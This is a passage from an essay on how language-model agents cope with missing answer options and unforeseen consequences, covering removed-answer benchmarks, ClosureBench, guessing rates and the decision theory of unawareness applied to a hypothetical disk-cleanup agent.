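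The legal lists test more than whether a model notices that the right answer is missing. To choose "none of the above", the model has to judge all ten articles, so a wrong choice may reflect poor legal judgement rather than an assumption that the list is complete. The results for lists of random choices are also hard to interpret, because GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused to answer about 46% of them, compared with 4% of most other lists. It gave no reason for refusing, so the refusals could be a crude way of rejecting a senseless list or something else.

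Fame can also make models more likely to choose a wrong option. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 22 fairly small models to choose among one famous wrong name, two obscure wrong names and "None of the above", which was correct. The models chose "None of the above" 11% of the time and the famous name 34% of the time.

Implausible options make a model look better at noticing a missing answer than it is, because a model can score well on those questions simply by rejecting many lists. When Ranario and colleagues took the wrong options from other datasets, so that a question about a tomato might list diseases of other crops, seven of the eight models answered "None of the above" more often, whether or not the true class was listed. Ministral 3 14B rejected the list in 66.5% of the questions where the true class was missing,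 but chose the true class in only 29.8% of the questions that included it.

### Permission to decline

In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about videos with the right answer removed. In one version they replaced it with "None of the above", in a second they told the model that it could answer "none", and in a third they gave no hint and asked it to choose as usual. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about long first-person videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected the missing answer in 60.6% of questions in the first version, 52.6% in the second and 1.4% in the third. GPT-4o detected it in 31%, 28% and 1%. Without a hint, no model in the main comparison exceeded 2.4% on either of the two question sets.

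The result without a hint is the least informative of the three, because a model that picks an option when told to is following instructions, and its choice doesn't show whether it treats the list as containing the right answer. But many real forms and menus also give no hint, and the person who reads the answer will see only the choice.

The models' confidence was a poor sign of whether the right answer was listed. Wang and colleagues report that it stayed near its usual level after the right answer was removed. Tam and colleagues found that it fell by an average of only about 3 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini. When exactly one article in Munot's legal lists was right, the models' confidence matched their accuracy to within 1 to 3 percentage points. When none was right and the list had no "none of the above" choice, they still gave their top choice an average probability of 0.83 to 0.87.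 The coin agent made the same mistake when it treated the odds between two false hypotheses as confidence that one of them was true. Good calibration on questions with a listed answer is therefore weak evidence of good calibration when the right answer is missing.

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used a less familiar format, which makes it harder for a model to rely on habits from ordinary tests. They took five questions about the same passage, pooled their options into one list of twenty, and asked the model to match each question to its answer. Then they deleted two of the five correct answers and told the model that some questions might have no answer in the list. Seven of eight open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) still chose an option for 87 to 100% of the unanswerable questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for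 17%, but its rate rose to 38% on graduate-level science questions and 54% on medical images.

Models' accuracy on answerable questions poorly predicted how often they answered unanswerable ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were each right about 75% of the time when an answer was available, but 3.6 Flash answered 28% of the unanswerable questions and 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70%. When the questions were ordinary multiple-choice with a printed "none of these" option, every model answered fewer unanswerable questions, but ten of the eleven also wrongly declined more answerable ones. Eltahir and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so the models may do better in normal use.

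Reasoning seems to help models detect missing answers. When Wang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL to check each option against the video step by step, its detection rate rose from 17% to 48% on questions that listed "None of the above" as an option. Its answers also grew from about 8 tokens (word fragments) to over 1,000, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%. Without a hint, it still detected only 4.4% of missing answers.

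Showing models more frames from each video made them better at ordinary questions but worse at noticing that the right answer was missing. Repeating one frame had almost no such effect on Gemma 3 12B, so input length does not explain the result. Perhaps the additional frames contain more details that fit a wrong option.

Training can improve a model's score when no listed answer is right, but lower it when one is. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions of this kind. Its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none of the above" was a wrong option.

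None of these removed-answer tests includes Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which led the overall ranking that the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published in late October. Newer models in the tests generally do better than their predecessors (GPT-5-mini does better than GPT-4.1-mini, for example), but the gains are uneven. In Kim and Jung's test, Claude Sonnet 5 made twice as many errors as Gemini 3.0 Flash, even though it solved slightly more of the original problems.

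### When the record really is complete

In a removed-answer test, the right response is always to reject the list. But some lists are complete, and an agent that doubts those will stall. ClosureBench, which Belardinelli and colleagues published in November 2026, tests for both errors, trusting an incomplete list and doubting a complete one. It gives the model a record with gaps and a rule for how to treat them, then changes only the rule.

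One of its 320 scenarios is the deployment request described earlier, in which the record shows that the software, here called Service F, passed its tests but does not mention the approval it also needs. The model has to say whether "Service F may deploy" is true, false or unknown. A program works out the correct answer in three steps:

1. It applies the rules to the stated facts until nothing new follows. If the statement is among the results, it is true.
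2. If the record explicitly denies the statement, it is false.
3. Otherwise the closure rule decides: "unknown" under the open-world assumption, "false" under the closed-world assumption, and one or the other under the local version, depending on whether the prompt declares the record complete for that kind of fact.

The first two steps settle nothing about Service F, so the answer depends on the rule.

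Belardinelli and colleagues gave six models 320 scenarios under each of three rules, or 960 questions per model. In 128 of the scenarios, the record settles the matter and the rule makes no difference. These scenarios raise the overall score so much that a program that always treated gaps the same way would get 70%. The same program would score zero on the stricter measure, which uses the other 192 scenarios and counts one as correct only if the model gets it right under all three rules.

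| Model | Overall accuracy | All three versions right, where the rule matters | Asks for information when it should deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 45.6% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 21.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 23.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.0% |

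The last column comes from a version in which the model approves a request, denies it or asks for more information. Five of the six models often asked for more information when the record already justified a denial. The same tendency appears in the basic test under the local rule. Both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium always correctly answered "unknown" where the record might be incomplete. But when told in the prompt that the record was complete, they correctly answered "false" only 50 to 62% of the time.

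These models treated complete records as incomplete, whereas the models in the removed-answer tests treated incomplete lists as complete. Both errors might come from relying on what is usually true and giving too little weight to the information in the prompt. Exam questions nearly always list the right answer, and a fact missing from an everyday record is usually just unknown. If this explanation is right, it would be a mistake to describe current models as simply too closed or too open.

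Two other versions of the test also gave mixed results. In one, the model consults two sources, one complete for certain facts and the other only partial. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly treated missing information as a "no" in 30% of the cases where it should have left the question open. DeepSeek V4 Pro never made that mistake, but it failed to conclude "no" in 14% of the cases where it should have.

In the other version, the set of complete facts changes during a conversation, from none to all to only some. All six models handled the first change almost perfectly. After the second, a "false" answer should stay "false" if the smaller set still covers it, but Mistral Medium went back to "unknown" in a third of such cases and Llama 4 Scout did so in 97%.

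Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests the questions are clear and that a model does not have to be new to answer them. But ClosureBench states the rule in every prompt and builds its scenarios from templates. A working agent usually has to find out for itself which records are complete, and that may well be the harder part.

### Guessing without a list

AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions without answer options, which the model can answer or decline. The firm's "hallucination rate" measures guessing as the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

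Two equally knowledgeable models can have very different guessing rates. If both answered 60% of the questions correctly, a model with a guessing rate of 50% would answer 20% of all questions wrongly, while one with a rate of 5% would answer only 2% wrongly.

A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero, so a low rate is not an achievement in itself. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B, and no other model was below 12%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but GPT-6 Astra beat it by 44 to 43 on the test's net score, which penalises wrong guesses. The firm's overall index gives accuracy twice the weight of not guessing.

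To decline here, a model must judge that none of the answers it can produce is good enough. This is closer to an agent's situation than rejecting a printed list, because the model has to produce the candidates itself. The tiny model's low rate also suggests that readiness to guess does not depend only on how much a model knows. However, the test measures uncertainty about answers to a clear question, and a model could do that very well and still overlook a consequence nobody asked about.

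### From lists to plans

A removed-answer test measures how a model chooses from a list, which is different from planning. In the test, someone else has written the options, and the right one has been deleted. An agent with an open-ended task has to come up with its own options, and no answer key shows which one it has missed. A model could fail the test and still plan well, because it would have thought of the missing option itself. Most of the models Kim and Jung tested could solve nearly all of the original problems. Passing doesn't show that a model plans well either, since rejecting four listed options does not require it to think of a side effect of its own action.

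The tests are most relevant when an agent is given a list of options, such as a set of tools, a page of search results or a few plans from another model. An agent that mistakes the least bad search result for the right one will then act on it.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, by Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), studies a task closer to planning. In the main task, an agent has to fetch a coin from a named room on a floor of nine rooms, without knowing which rooms connect. They compared an "aggressive" strategy, which fills in the missing connections with assumptions and plans all the way to the coin, with a "conservative" one, which relies only on connections the agent has seen and plans one stretch at a time. The model wrote the plan itself in some trials, and in others it wrote a formal description of the floor, from which a conventional planning program calculated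 the route.

Across three models, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, aggressive and conservative agents reached the coin about equally often. The aggressive agents made many more failed moves, and without information about likely layouts they made only slightly fewer calls to the model. When Huang and colleagues supplied statistics about the layouts, the aggressive agents needed around 40% fewer calls than the conservative ones. An agent that began aggressively and became conservative after several failures often got much of both benefits, fewer calls and fewer failed moves, though not with every model.

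The models that wrote formal descriptions treated these statistics almost as facts. A model told that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83% of cases would often write the connection into its description as if it were certain. The planning language has no easy way to express "probably", which encourages this. The risk of error grows with each such assumption. If a route relies on five independent connections that are each 83% likely, the chance that all five exist is 39%. The statistics in the experiment were accurate, and Huang and colleagues did not test inaccurate ones.

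The conservative agents, which were instructed to use only what they had observed, almost never relied on an unseen connection. The same models can therefore fill gaps or leave them open, depending on the prompt.

Even this experiment leaves out much of what makes an incomplete plan dangerous. The agent does not know where the doors are, but it knows that rooms have doors and that it can only move and take the coin. When it tries to walk through a wall, the simulator rejects the move and nothing changes. But the disk agent's command to delete the only copy of the results would work, with no error message.

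## Giving weight to outcomes the agent cannot describe

Before deleting the folder, the disk agent could suspect that deletion might have an effect it has not thought of. To act on that suspicion, it has to represent a possibility it cannot describe and weigh that possibility against outcomes it can describe.

### Knowing that something is missing

Economists usually model knowledge with a set of states. An event is a subset of the states, such as all those in which it rains, and an agent knows an event if it happens in every state the agent considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argued in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that such a model cannot represent an agent that is aware of some things and unaware of others.

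One of their examples is a man who has a house built and does not foresee that city regulations could rule out the driveway he wants. They make three assumptions about him. First, while he is unaware of this possibility, he does not know that the regulations rule out the driveway, and he does not know that he does not know it. Second, he can never know that he is unaware of this particular possibility. Third, if he is unaware of it, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.

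Each assumption sounds harmless, but together they lead to a contradiction. K(E) is the event that he knows E, U(E) is the event that he is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not". If he is unaware of E, he is also unaware of U(E), so he does not know ¬KU(E), the fact that he does not know he is unaware of E. But he can never know that he is unaware of E, so ¬KU(E) holds in every state. In the usual model an agent knows whatever holds in every state, because it holds in all the states he considers possible. He would therefore both know and not know ¬KU(E), so he cannot be unaware of E.

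A weaker rule does not help much. Dekel and colleagues show that even if agents must know trivial truths, such as that rain implies rain, only about things they are aware of, an agent that is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing. They attribute this problem to using the same states for the world as the analyst describes it and the world as the agent sees it.

Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, avoids this by using several sets of states, some with a richer vocabulary than others. The homeowner's states are described without reference to the regulations, so claims about the regulations are neither true nor false in those states. Schipper also shows how unawareness would appear in behaviour. An agent is unaware of an event if its choices depend neither on what its options yield when the event happens nor on what they yield when it does not. An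 agent that gives the event probability zero ignores only what its options yield when the event happens.

The standard model may not need replacing. In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2015) object that the proof needs the three assumptions to hold in every state, including states that are there only to represent what the agent considers possible. If the assumptions need to hold only in the states the model is meant to describe, a standard model with three states allows unawareness. In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) instead revises the rule that agents know whatever holds in every state, also to allow unawareness in the standard model.

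But Fritz and Lederman found a new difficulty. Suppose that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of B, and that anyone aware of "not A" is aware of A. In a standard model, "rain" is the same set of states as "rain, and something that is always true", so an agent aware of rain is also aware of the event that always happens. That event is the negation of the impossible event, so the agent is aware of the impossible event too. The impossible event is the same set as "the impossible event, and snow", so the agent is also aware of snow and, by the same reasoning, of every other event. Fritz and Lederman distinguish three senses of awareness: attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. They argue that the assumption about "A and B" fails for two of these, so standard models of those two may still be possible.

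These repairs let an agent be unaware of something, but they are not enough to let it suspect that it is. Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, extended the logic of knowledge with quantifiers, the symbols for "there is" and "for all". Here A(p) means "the agent is aware of p" and X(p) means "the agent explicitly knows p", which requires that the agent is aware of p and that p holds in every state it considers possible. The formula X(∃p ¬A(p)) means that the agent knows there is some fact it is unaware of. With the symbols in the other order, ∃p X(¬A(p)) means that there is a particular fact the agent knows it is unaware of. A family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist knows that the oncologist is aware of relevant things that she is not, but she does not know what they are, since she would then be aware of them.

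In this logic, under the usual assumptions about awareness, an agent could not be unsure whether it was aware of everything. An agent that knows what it is aware of is aware of the same things in every state it considers possible. Since every state used the same language, its awareness covered the whole language in all of those states or in none. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) solved this by letting the language differ from state to state. The disk agent can then be unsure whether its list is complete. But to choose, it also needs to know how much weight to give that doubt.

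### A placeholder with a probability and a utility

Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, developed a theory of choice that gives weight to an agent's doubt that it can list every consequence. They start with the set of actions A and the set of consequences C that the agent can list, and add a catch-all consequence x, which means "none of the consequences in C". It may stand for one unknown consequence, many, or none. A state assigns each action either a listed consequence or x.

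Their example is a choice between two medicines for the same condition. The old one has a long record. The new one has done better in tests but might have side effects that nobody will discover for some time. Each medicine can succeed, fail or do something unforeseen, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 states.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 | s8 | s9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine | success | failure | success | failure | x | x | success | failure | x |
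| New medicine | success | success | failure | failure | success | failure | x | x | x |

A closed model would contain only s1 to s4, the states the agent can fully describe. Adding x to the disk agent's problem gives 27 states, but the agent can fully describe only the original 8.

Karni and Vierø want the agent's choices to reveal its attitude to the unknown, so they consider only bets that somebody could settle afterwards. A bookmaker can promise $100 if something unforeseen happens. The bookmaker can also promise to deliver the unforeseen consequence itself, x, in s5 to s9, because by then everybody will know what it is, but not in s1, where nothing new turns up.

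They adapt the usual conditions for expected utility to these bets and add one more, that the agent's ranking of x against the listed consequences does not depend on what a bet pays in s1 to s4. They prove that an agent meets these conditions if and only if it ranks each option f as if by

V(f) = Σ π(s)·u(f(s)) over s1 to s4 + Σ π(s)·u\*(f(s)) over s5 to s9.

Here π(s) is the agent's probability for state s, f(s) is what the option leads to in that state, and u is the utility of a listed consequence. The function u\* agrees with u on the listed consequences and also assigns x a value, u\*(x), which is the utility of the unknown. The agent's preferences determine π uniquely, and they determine u\*(x) once the values of success and failure fix the scale. Karni and Vierø interpret differences in u\*(x) between agents as differences in attitude, with a lower value indicating more fear of the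 unknown and a higher value more excitement about it.

Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old drug succeeds with probability 0.6 and never causes a surprise, so it is worth 0.6. The new drug succeeds with probability 0.7 if nothing unforeseen happens. If the chance of a surprise is p, the new drug is worth 0.7(1 − p) + p·u\*(x). With u\*(x) = −4, this equals 0.7 − 4.7p, which is less than the old drug's 0.6 if p is above about 2.1%. A closed agent would always choose the new drug.

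| Utility of the unknown, u\*(x) | Chance of a surprise above which the agent prefers the old drug |
|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | never |
| 0 | 14.3% |
| −1 | 5.9% |
| −4 | 2.1% |
| −100 | 0.1% |

The choice depends on how the surprise compares with the alternative. If u\*(x) is 0.65, a surprise makes the new drug slightly worse than expected but still better than the old one.

Now suppose the old drug is the better one, with a success rate of 0.7 against 0.6, and set u\*(x) to 1.5, so that the agent expects a surprise to be better than success. The new drug is worth 0.6 + 0.9p, which is more than 0.7 if p is above about 11%. A closed agent would choose the old drug, so allowing for the unknown has made this agent bolder. Karni and Vierø describe a similar case, in which the agent picks the new medicine because it values the unforeseen more than success. Knowing that its list is incomplete therefore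 doesn't necessarily make an agent cautious. The agent in the first case was cautious because u\*(x) was set to −4.

The placeholder also has no effect on a choice if every option is equally likely to lead to x. If each has the same chance p, every option's value becomes (1 − p) times what it was, plus p·u\*(x), so the ranking stays the same. A general sense that anything might happen therefore doesn't help the agent choose. The agent has to judge which options are more likely to bring surprises, and familiar options can bring them too. If the old drug in the first case has a 1% chance of a surprise, its value falls to 0.554, and the new drug stays ahead until its own chance of a surprise exceeds 3.1%.

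Karni and Vierø contrast their model with one by Grant and Quiggin (2015), which has no such threshold. In Grant and Quiggin's model, an unfavourable surprise is worse than every listed consequence, and any option that could lead to one ranks below every option that cannot lead to a surprise. An agent that ranked options this way would refuse the new drug however small the chance of an unfavourable surprise.

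An agent's choices can sometimes show that it is allowing for outcomes it cannot describe. Suppose u\*(x) is −4, the new drug has a 5% chance of a surprise, and the old drug has a success rate of 0.6 again. If the agent is offered a prize for naming a drug that will succeed, it names the new one, which succeeds with probability 0.665. But the new drug is worth only 0.465, so the agent takes the old one. An agent that recognised only success and failure would have no reason to bet on one drug and take the other.

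The placeholder can also give the disk agent a reason to ask questions. If the agent gives x the probability and utility that the missing outcome really has, and expects the colleague to recognise any problem, it values asking the colleague as highly as an agent that knows of the danger would. It can work out the value of asking without knowing what the problem might be.

Karni and Vierø point out that the placeholder x can also stand for consequences the agent knows about but has forgotten to consider. It does not cover missing options, which they leave for future work. It also does not cover missing objectives, because a loss that the agent foresees but gives no weight is not a surprise.

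### Surprises that correct an agent, and surprises that never come

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) shows that an agent may never discover what its model leaves out, even if it acts repeatedly. The agent in the paper assigns probabilities to several causal models, each a set of equations for how the variables in its world affect one another. In each round it takes the action that looks best, counting both the immediate payoff and the value of what it expects to learn. It then observes the result and updates its beliefs, or replaces them if they had ruled that result out.

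An agent is in a steady state when its action is optimal given its beliefs and the results of that action never change those beliefs. The beliefs may be false. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn because its members believe that the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe values a day with the ritual at 9 and a day without it at 0. The sun rises every day, as they predict. They could disprove the belief by skipping the ritual once, but they don't because they expect that the sun would then not rise.

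The other main example is the story of a colonial governor in India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects the bounty to cost 1 and the cobras to disappear, for a payoff of −1, compared with −2 for doing nothing. But people start breeding cobras to collect the bounty, some of the snakes escape, and the payoff is −5. The governor's model does not include breeding, so he cannot explain the result. He abandons the model and cancels the bounty. His mistake did more harm than the tribe's, but acting on it showed him that his model was wrong.

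An agent can also keep changing its mind forever. Suppose two levers each pay out half the time, but the agent is certain that one pays out 75% of the time and the other 50%. It doesn't know which is which. If it keeps pulling the left lever, it sees a payout about half the time and concludes that the right lever is the better one. It switches, sees the same rate from the right lever, and eventually switches back. Like the coin agent, it has only false hypotheses and treats evidence against one as evidence for the other.

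None of these agents considers that its current beliefs might be incomplete, even if surprises have forced it to abandon earlier ones. Halpern and colleagues therefore add two quantities. The chance that action a will produce a result the agent cannot explain is ξ(a), and the value of learning something unforeseeable is v\*. The value of the action becomes

ξ(a)·v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (value of a under the agent's current beliefs),

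where the value in brackets includes the discounted value of later choices.

If we ignore the future for now and assume that doing nothing holds no surprises and that v\* is −5, the bounty is worth −5ξ − (1 − ξ) = −1 − 4ξ. Doing nothing is worth −2, so the governor refrains if ξ is above 1/4. He could not have known that −5 was the right figure, however, and the threshold would be 1/2 with a v\* of −3 and 1/8 with a v\* of −9.

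The answer can change a lot when future years count. Suppose the governor values each year at 90% of the one before, and a surprise would come in the first year if at all. Doing nothing forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, and a bounty that works is worth −10. If he loses 5 to a surprise in the first year, and can then cancel the bounty and go back to −2 a year, v\* is −5 + 0.9 × (−20) = −23. He should try the bounty unless ξ is above 10/13, or about 77%. But if nobody can get rid of the extra snakes and he loses 5 every year, v\* is −50 and the threshold is 1/4 again. The chance of a surprise and the first-year loss are the same in both cases, so the thresholds differ only because the governor can undo his mistake in the first case.

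The extra term is less likely to help the tribe. Suppose its members think there is a 10% chance that skipping the ritual would lead to something they cannot explain. To justify giving up a day worth 9, the surprise would have to be worth 90 more than the dark day they expect. Halpern and colleagues note that possible novelty matters only when the known options have low payoffs. An agent can therefore keep a comfortable false belief even when it knows it may be missing something. For the same reason, an agent with a fixed v\* finds surprises more attractive as its known options get worse, so it is most willing to gamble when it is doing badly.

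### Whether a catch-all can have a probability

Both models need a probability for something the agent cannot describe, and many philosophers doubt that there is a principled way to choose one. De Canson (2024) sets out their case in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* before answering it. Wesley Salmon, for example, wrote of the "utter intractability" of the probability of the catch-all, the hypothesis "none of the above". People normally judge how probable a hypothesis is partly by how well it fits the evidence, but the catch-all makes no predictions, so it is unclear what would count as a good fit.

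The coin agent, which considers only a 0.4 and a 0.7 chance of heads, has this problem if it sets aside 1% for "neither". To update that 1%, it needs to know how probable its evidence would be if neither hypothesis were true. It could assume that the true chance of heads is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the tosses split evenly, the probability of "neither" rises to about 2% after 100 tosses, 10% after 200 and 82% after 400. The specific hypothesis that the coin is fair, also starting at 1%, would have reached 99% after 400 tosses, so the agent can still detect its error with the vague alternative, but more slowly.

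However, the agent has now partly described the unknown, as a coin with some other fixed bias. If the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, the count would be the same and the agent would take the coin to be fair. The real force of the objection seems to be that an agent can calculate with a catch-all only after giving it some content, and the truth may lie outside that content too.

De Canson replies that people often know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing what it contains. Someone about to unwrap a book may have thought only of novels and poems. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, "something else" may well be the most likely answer. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has reason to expect the present ones to fail too. Named hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. A person with no training in physics who hears of two rival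 theories is no better able to assess either one than to assess "neither".

De Canson adds that orthodox Bayesians cannot avoid catch-alls. Standard probability theory requires an agent that considers "a novel or poems" to also consider its negation, "something else", which is a catch-all. If the agent later thinks of short stories, it splits "something else" into short stories and whatever remains.

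The reply refutes the claim that no evidence can bear on a catch-all. If the disk agent has carried out 200 similar deletions and six had consequences it had not listed, 3% is a reasonable first estimate of ξ. But this estimate depends on the new deletion resembling the earlier ones, and an agent most needs an estimate for an action unlike any it has tried.

It is also unclear how the estimate should change after a surprise. Karni and Vierø observe that when explorers discovered an unsuspected region of the Earth, fewer regions remained to be found, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA raised new questions and made people feel more ignorant. Their theory therefore allows the probability of the unknown to fall, rise or stay the same after a discovery. But it does require the agent's other probabilities to keep the same ratios to one another, a rule called reverse Bayesianism.

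De Canson mentions that an agent could use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. A range reflects the evidence more faithfully but may not settle the choice. If u\*(x) is −4 and the chance of a surprise is between 1% and 5%, the new drug is worth between 0.465 and 0.653, a range that includes the old drug's value of 0.6.

An estimate based on past surprises also depends on what counts as a surprise. If the disk agent frees 50 gigabytes by destroying the only copy of the results, a listed outcome has literally happened and x has not. Similarly, a drug in the medicine example could cure a patient and also have a side effect that nobody foresaw. That example works only if "success" means that the drug cures the patient and nothing else that matters happens. The disk agent has to read "frees 50 gigabytes" in the same way, or x will not cover the loss.

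### Good unknowns and bad ones

De Canson's defence concerns only how likely the unknown is. The agent also has to decide how good or bad it would be, which is often harder. The person unwrapping the present knows that the surprise will be a book, but the disk agent knows of no similar limit on what deletion might do. A record of past surprises may also miss the worst ones, which tend to be rare.

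The theory of Karni and Vierø also gives every unknown the same utility. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, argues that this is too crude. Someone might reasonably expect the unknown effects of artificial intelligence to be good in radiology and bad in warfare. Unknown effects in medicine can also be good or bad. People worried about unknown harms from COVID-19 vaccines, while the drug sildenafil became Viagra because of a side effect that nobody had anticipated.

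Ignoring such differences can make a consistent person look irrational. Vierø imagines someone who prefers one vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to a second one with the same scientific description as the first. An analyst who records both as "vaccine" will conclude that she prefers vaccination to no vaccination and also the reverse. But her choices are consistent if she expects any unknown effect of the first vaccine to be good and any unknown effect of the second to be bad. This does not show that she has good grounds for either expectation.

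Vierø solves this by letting the utility of the unknown depend on both the option and the state. For the two medicines, this replaces the single utility of x with as many as six, because each drug leads to x in three of the nine states. Vierø also describes a test for whether somebody distinguishes between unknowns. The person compares two options that lead to the same listed consequence in every state except one, where both lead to x. A preference between them shows that the person expects different surprises from them.

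The test cannot show how many kinds of surprise the person has in mind. Any unknown she ranks between the best and the worst is worth the same to her as some gamble between those two, so a model with two unknowns fits her choices as well as a model with ten. The freedom to assign values to unknowns makes the theory harder to refute, because different values can explain many different choices between unfamiliar options. It also leaves the designer of an AI agent with more numbers to justify.

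Still, an agent probably needs at least two values of v\*. Halpern and colleagues use the same v\* for every action and vary only the chance of a surprise. Suppose the disk agent sets v\* to −1,000 and sees a 5% chance that looking through the folder before deleting it will turn up something it cannot explain. Looking first then reduces the value of its plan by about 55, more than twice the difference between deleting the folder and compressing the archive, so the agent has no reason to look. It deletes the folder unopened if it ignores the chance that deletion will bring a surprise, and may compress the archive instead if it allows for that chance. But a surprise from looking is far less dangerous than one from deleting, because the files are still there and the agent can change its plan.

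## Finding options the agent does not know it has

A catch-all outcome can stand for the unforeseen effects of a known action. No similar placeholder works for missing options, because an agent cannot carry out "something else". Deleting the folder can destroy the only copy of the results even if the disk agent has not thought of that, but the agent is very unlikely to move the folder to cheaper storage by accident. It could compress archives every month for years, get exactly the outcome it predicted, and never learn that cheaper storage was available unless it searched or somebody told it.

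### Exploring for new actions

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each move. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest long-run average reward. For the disk agent, the states might be how full the disk is each week, and the actions might be its three ways of freeing space. An agent may have to learn the probabilities and rewards by trial and error, but standard learning methods start with a full list of actions.

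*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) drops that assumption. Its agent starts out aware of only some states and actions, and can perform only the actions it knows. Unknown states cause little trouble, because the agent finds them through actions it already knows. To find unknown actions, it has a special "explore" action, which leaves the state of the world unchanged but may reveal a new action. The chance that it does is D(j,t), where j is the number of actions still undiscovered and t − 1 is the number of times the agent has already explored without success. So D(1,t) is the chance of success on try t when one action is undiscovered.

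The chance of finding an option can change as the search goes on. It rises as somebody feels for the power button on a new phone, since each failed press leaves less of the phone to check. It may fall as a mathematician looks for a proof. The chance stays the same if the agent tests possibilities at random.

The main theorem concerns the sum D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) and so on. If every term is below 1, the sum is finite, and a missing action could yield more reward than the known ones, then there is a fixed shortfall that no learning method can be sure of avoiding, however long the agent has. (If the process has only one state, the condition applies to D(j,1), D(j,2) and so on, where j is the number of missing actions.) This holds even if the agent knows how many actions there are and how much reward the best one yields. If the sum is infinite, an agent can learn to act nearly optimally even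 without knowing how many actions are missing.

The agent misses an action only if it fails on every try. The probability of this after T tries is the product of the factors 1 − D(1,t). If D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)², the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and their product is (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), which stays above one half. If D(1,t) = 1/(t+1), the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so the product is 1/(T + 1), which approaches zero as T grows.

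| Number of tries | Chance of having missed the action if D = 1/(t+1)² | If D = 1/(t+1) | If D is always 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 9.1% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 1.0% | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.1% | 0.004% |

In the first case the agent can explore forever and still miss the action half the time. In the other two it is certain to find the action eventually, but that may be too late to matter. Halpern and colleagues consider a case in which the sum of the first T chances grows without limit, but only as fast as ln(ln T + 1). The agent would need roughly 10^43 tries to cut the chance of a miss to 1%.

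An agent has to know D to tell which case it is in, and it can learn little about D from its own failures. A hundred failures in a row are about as likely in the first case (50.5%) as in the last (36.6%), but further search is nearly hopeless in the first and likely to succeed within a few hundred tries in the last. The agent would also fail a hundred times if nothing were missing. Estimating the chance of an unforeseen outcome is difficult for the same reason.

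The theorem also leaves out the resources used in searching, because any finite amount has no effect on a long-run average. Suppose the missing option is worth 20 more than the best known one, and one search uses resources worth 5. If the agent faces the choice only once, searching is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 25%. If the agent will make the same choice every month for a year, a discovery could gain 240, and the threshold drops to about 2%. Searching therefore makes most sense for routine work, where agents are also most likely to skip it out of habit.

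### A robot that learned to walk

*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) applied this theory to a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joints. The robot had to get from the centre of an arena to the edge, five metres away, using any gait that worked. An action was a sequence of four joint positions lasting about half a second. Most sequences made the robot fall over, and it had to discover the few useful ones.

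The learning program ran for 24 hours in each of three set-ups. Two used brute force. In the third, a human expert supplied hints, such as a way to stand up and the advice that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too.

| Search | Possible actions | Useful actions found | Best average progress per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force, coarse joint positions | 17 million | 131 | 4.3 cm |
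| Brute force, finer positions | 282 billion | 89 | 6.8 cm |
| With an expert's hints | 6.6 trillion | 180 | 8.4 cm |

The robot found more than 15 gaits that got it to the edge without falling. The best one went backwards, which Rong and colleagues had not expected. A robot trying random sequences for the same length of time never got further than 34 centimetres. Another looked for useful actions and repeated each one. It found only one stable gait, less than a tenth as fast as the first robot's best. When the expert gave bad hints, the first robot did worse than with brute force. Each set-up had only one run, so luck may explain some of the differences.

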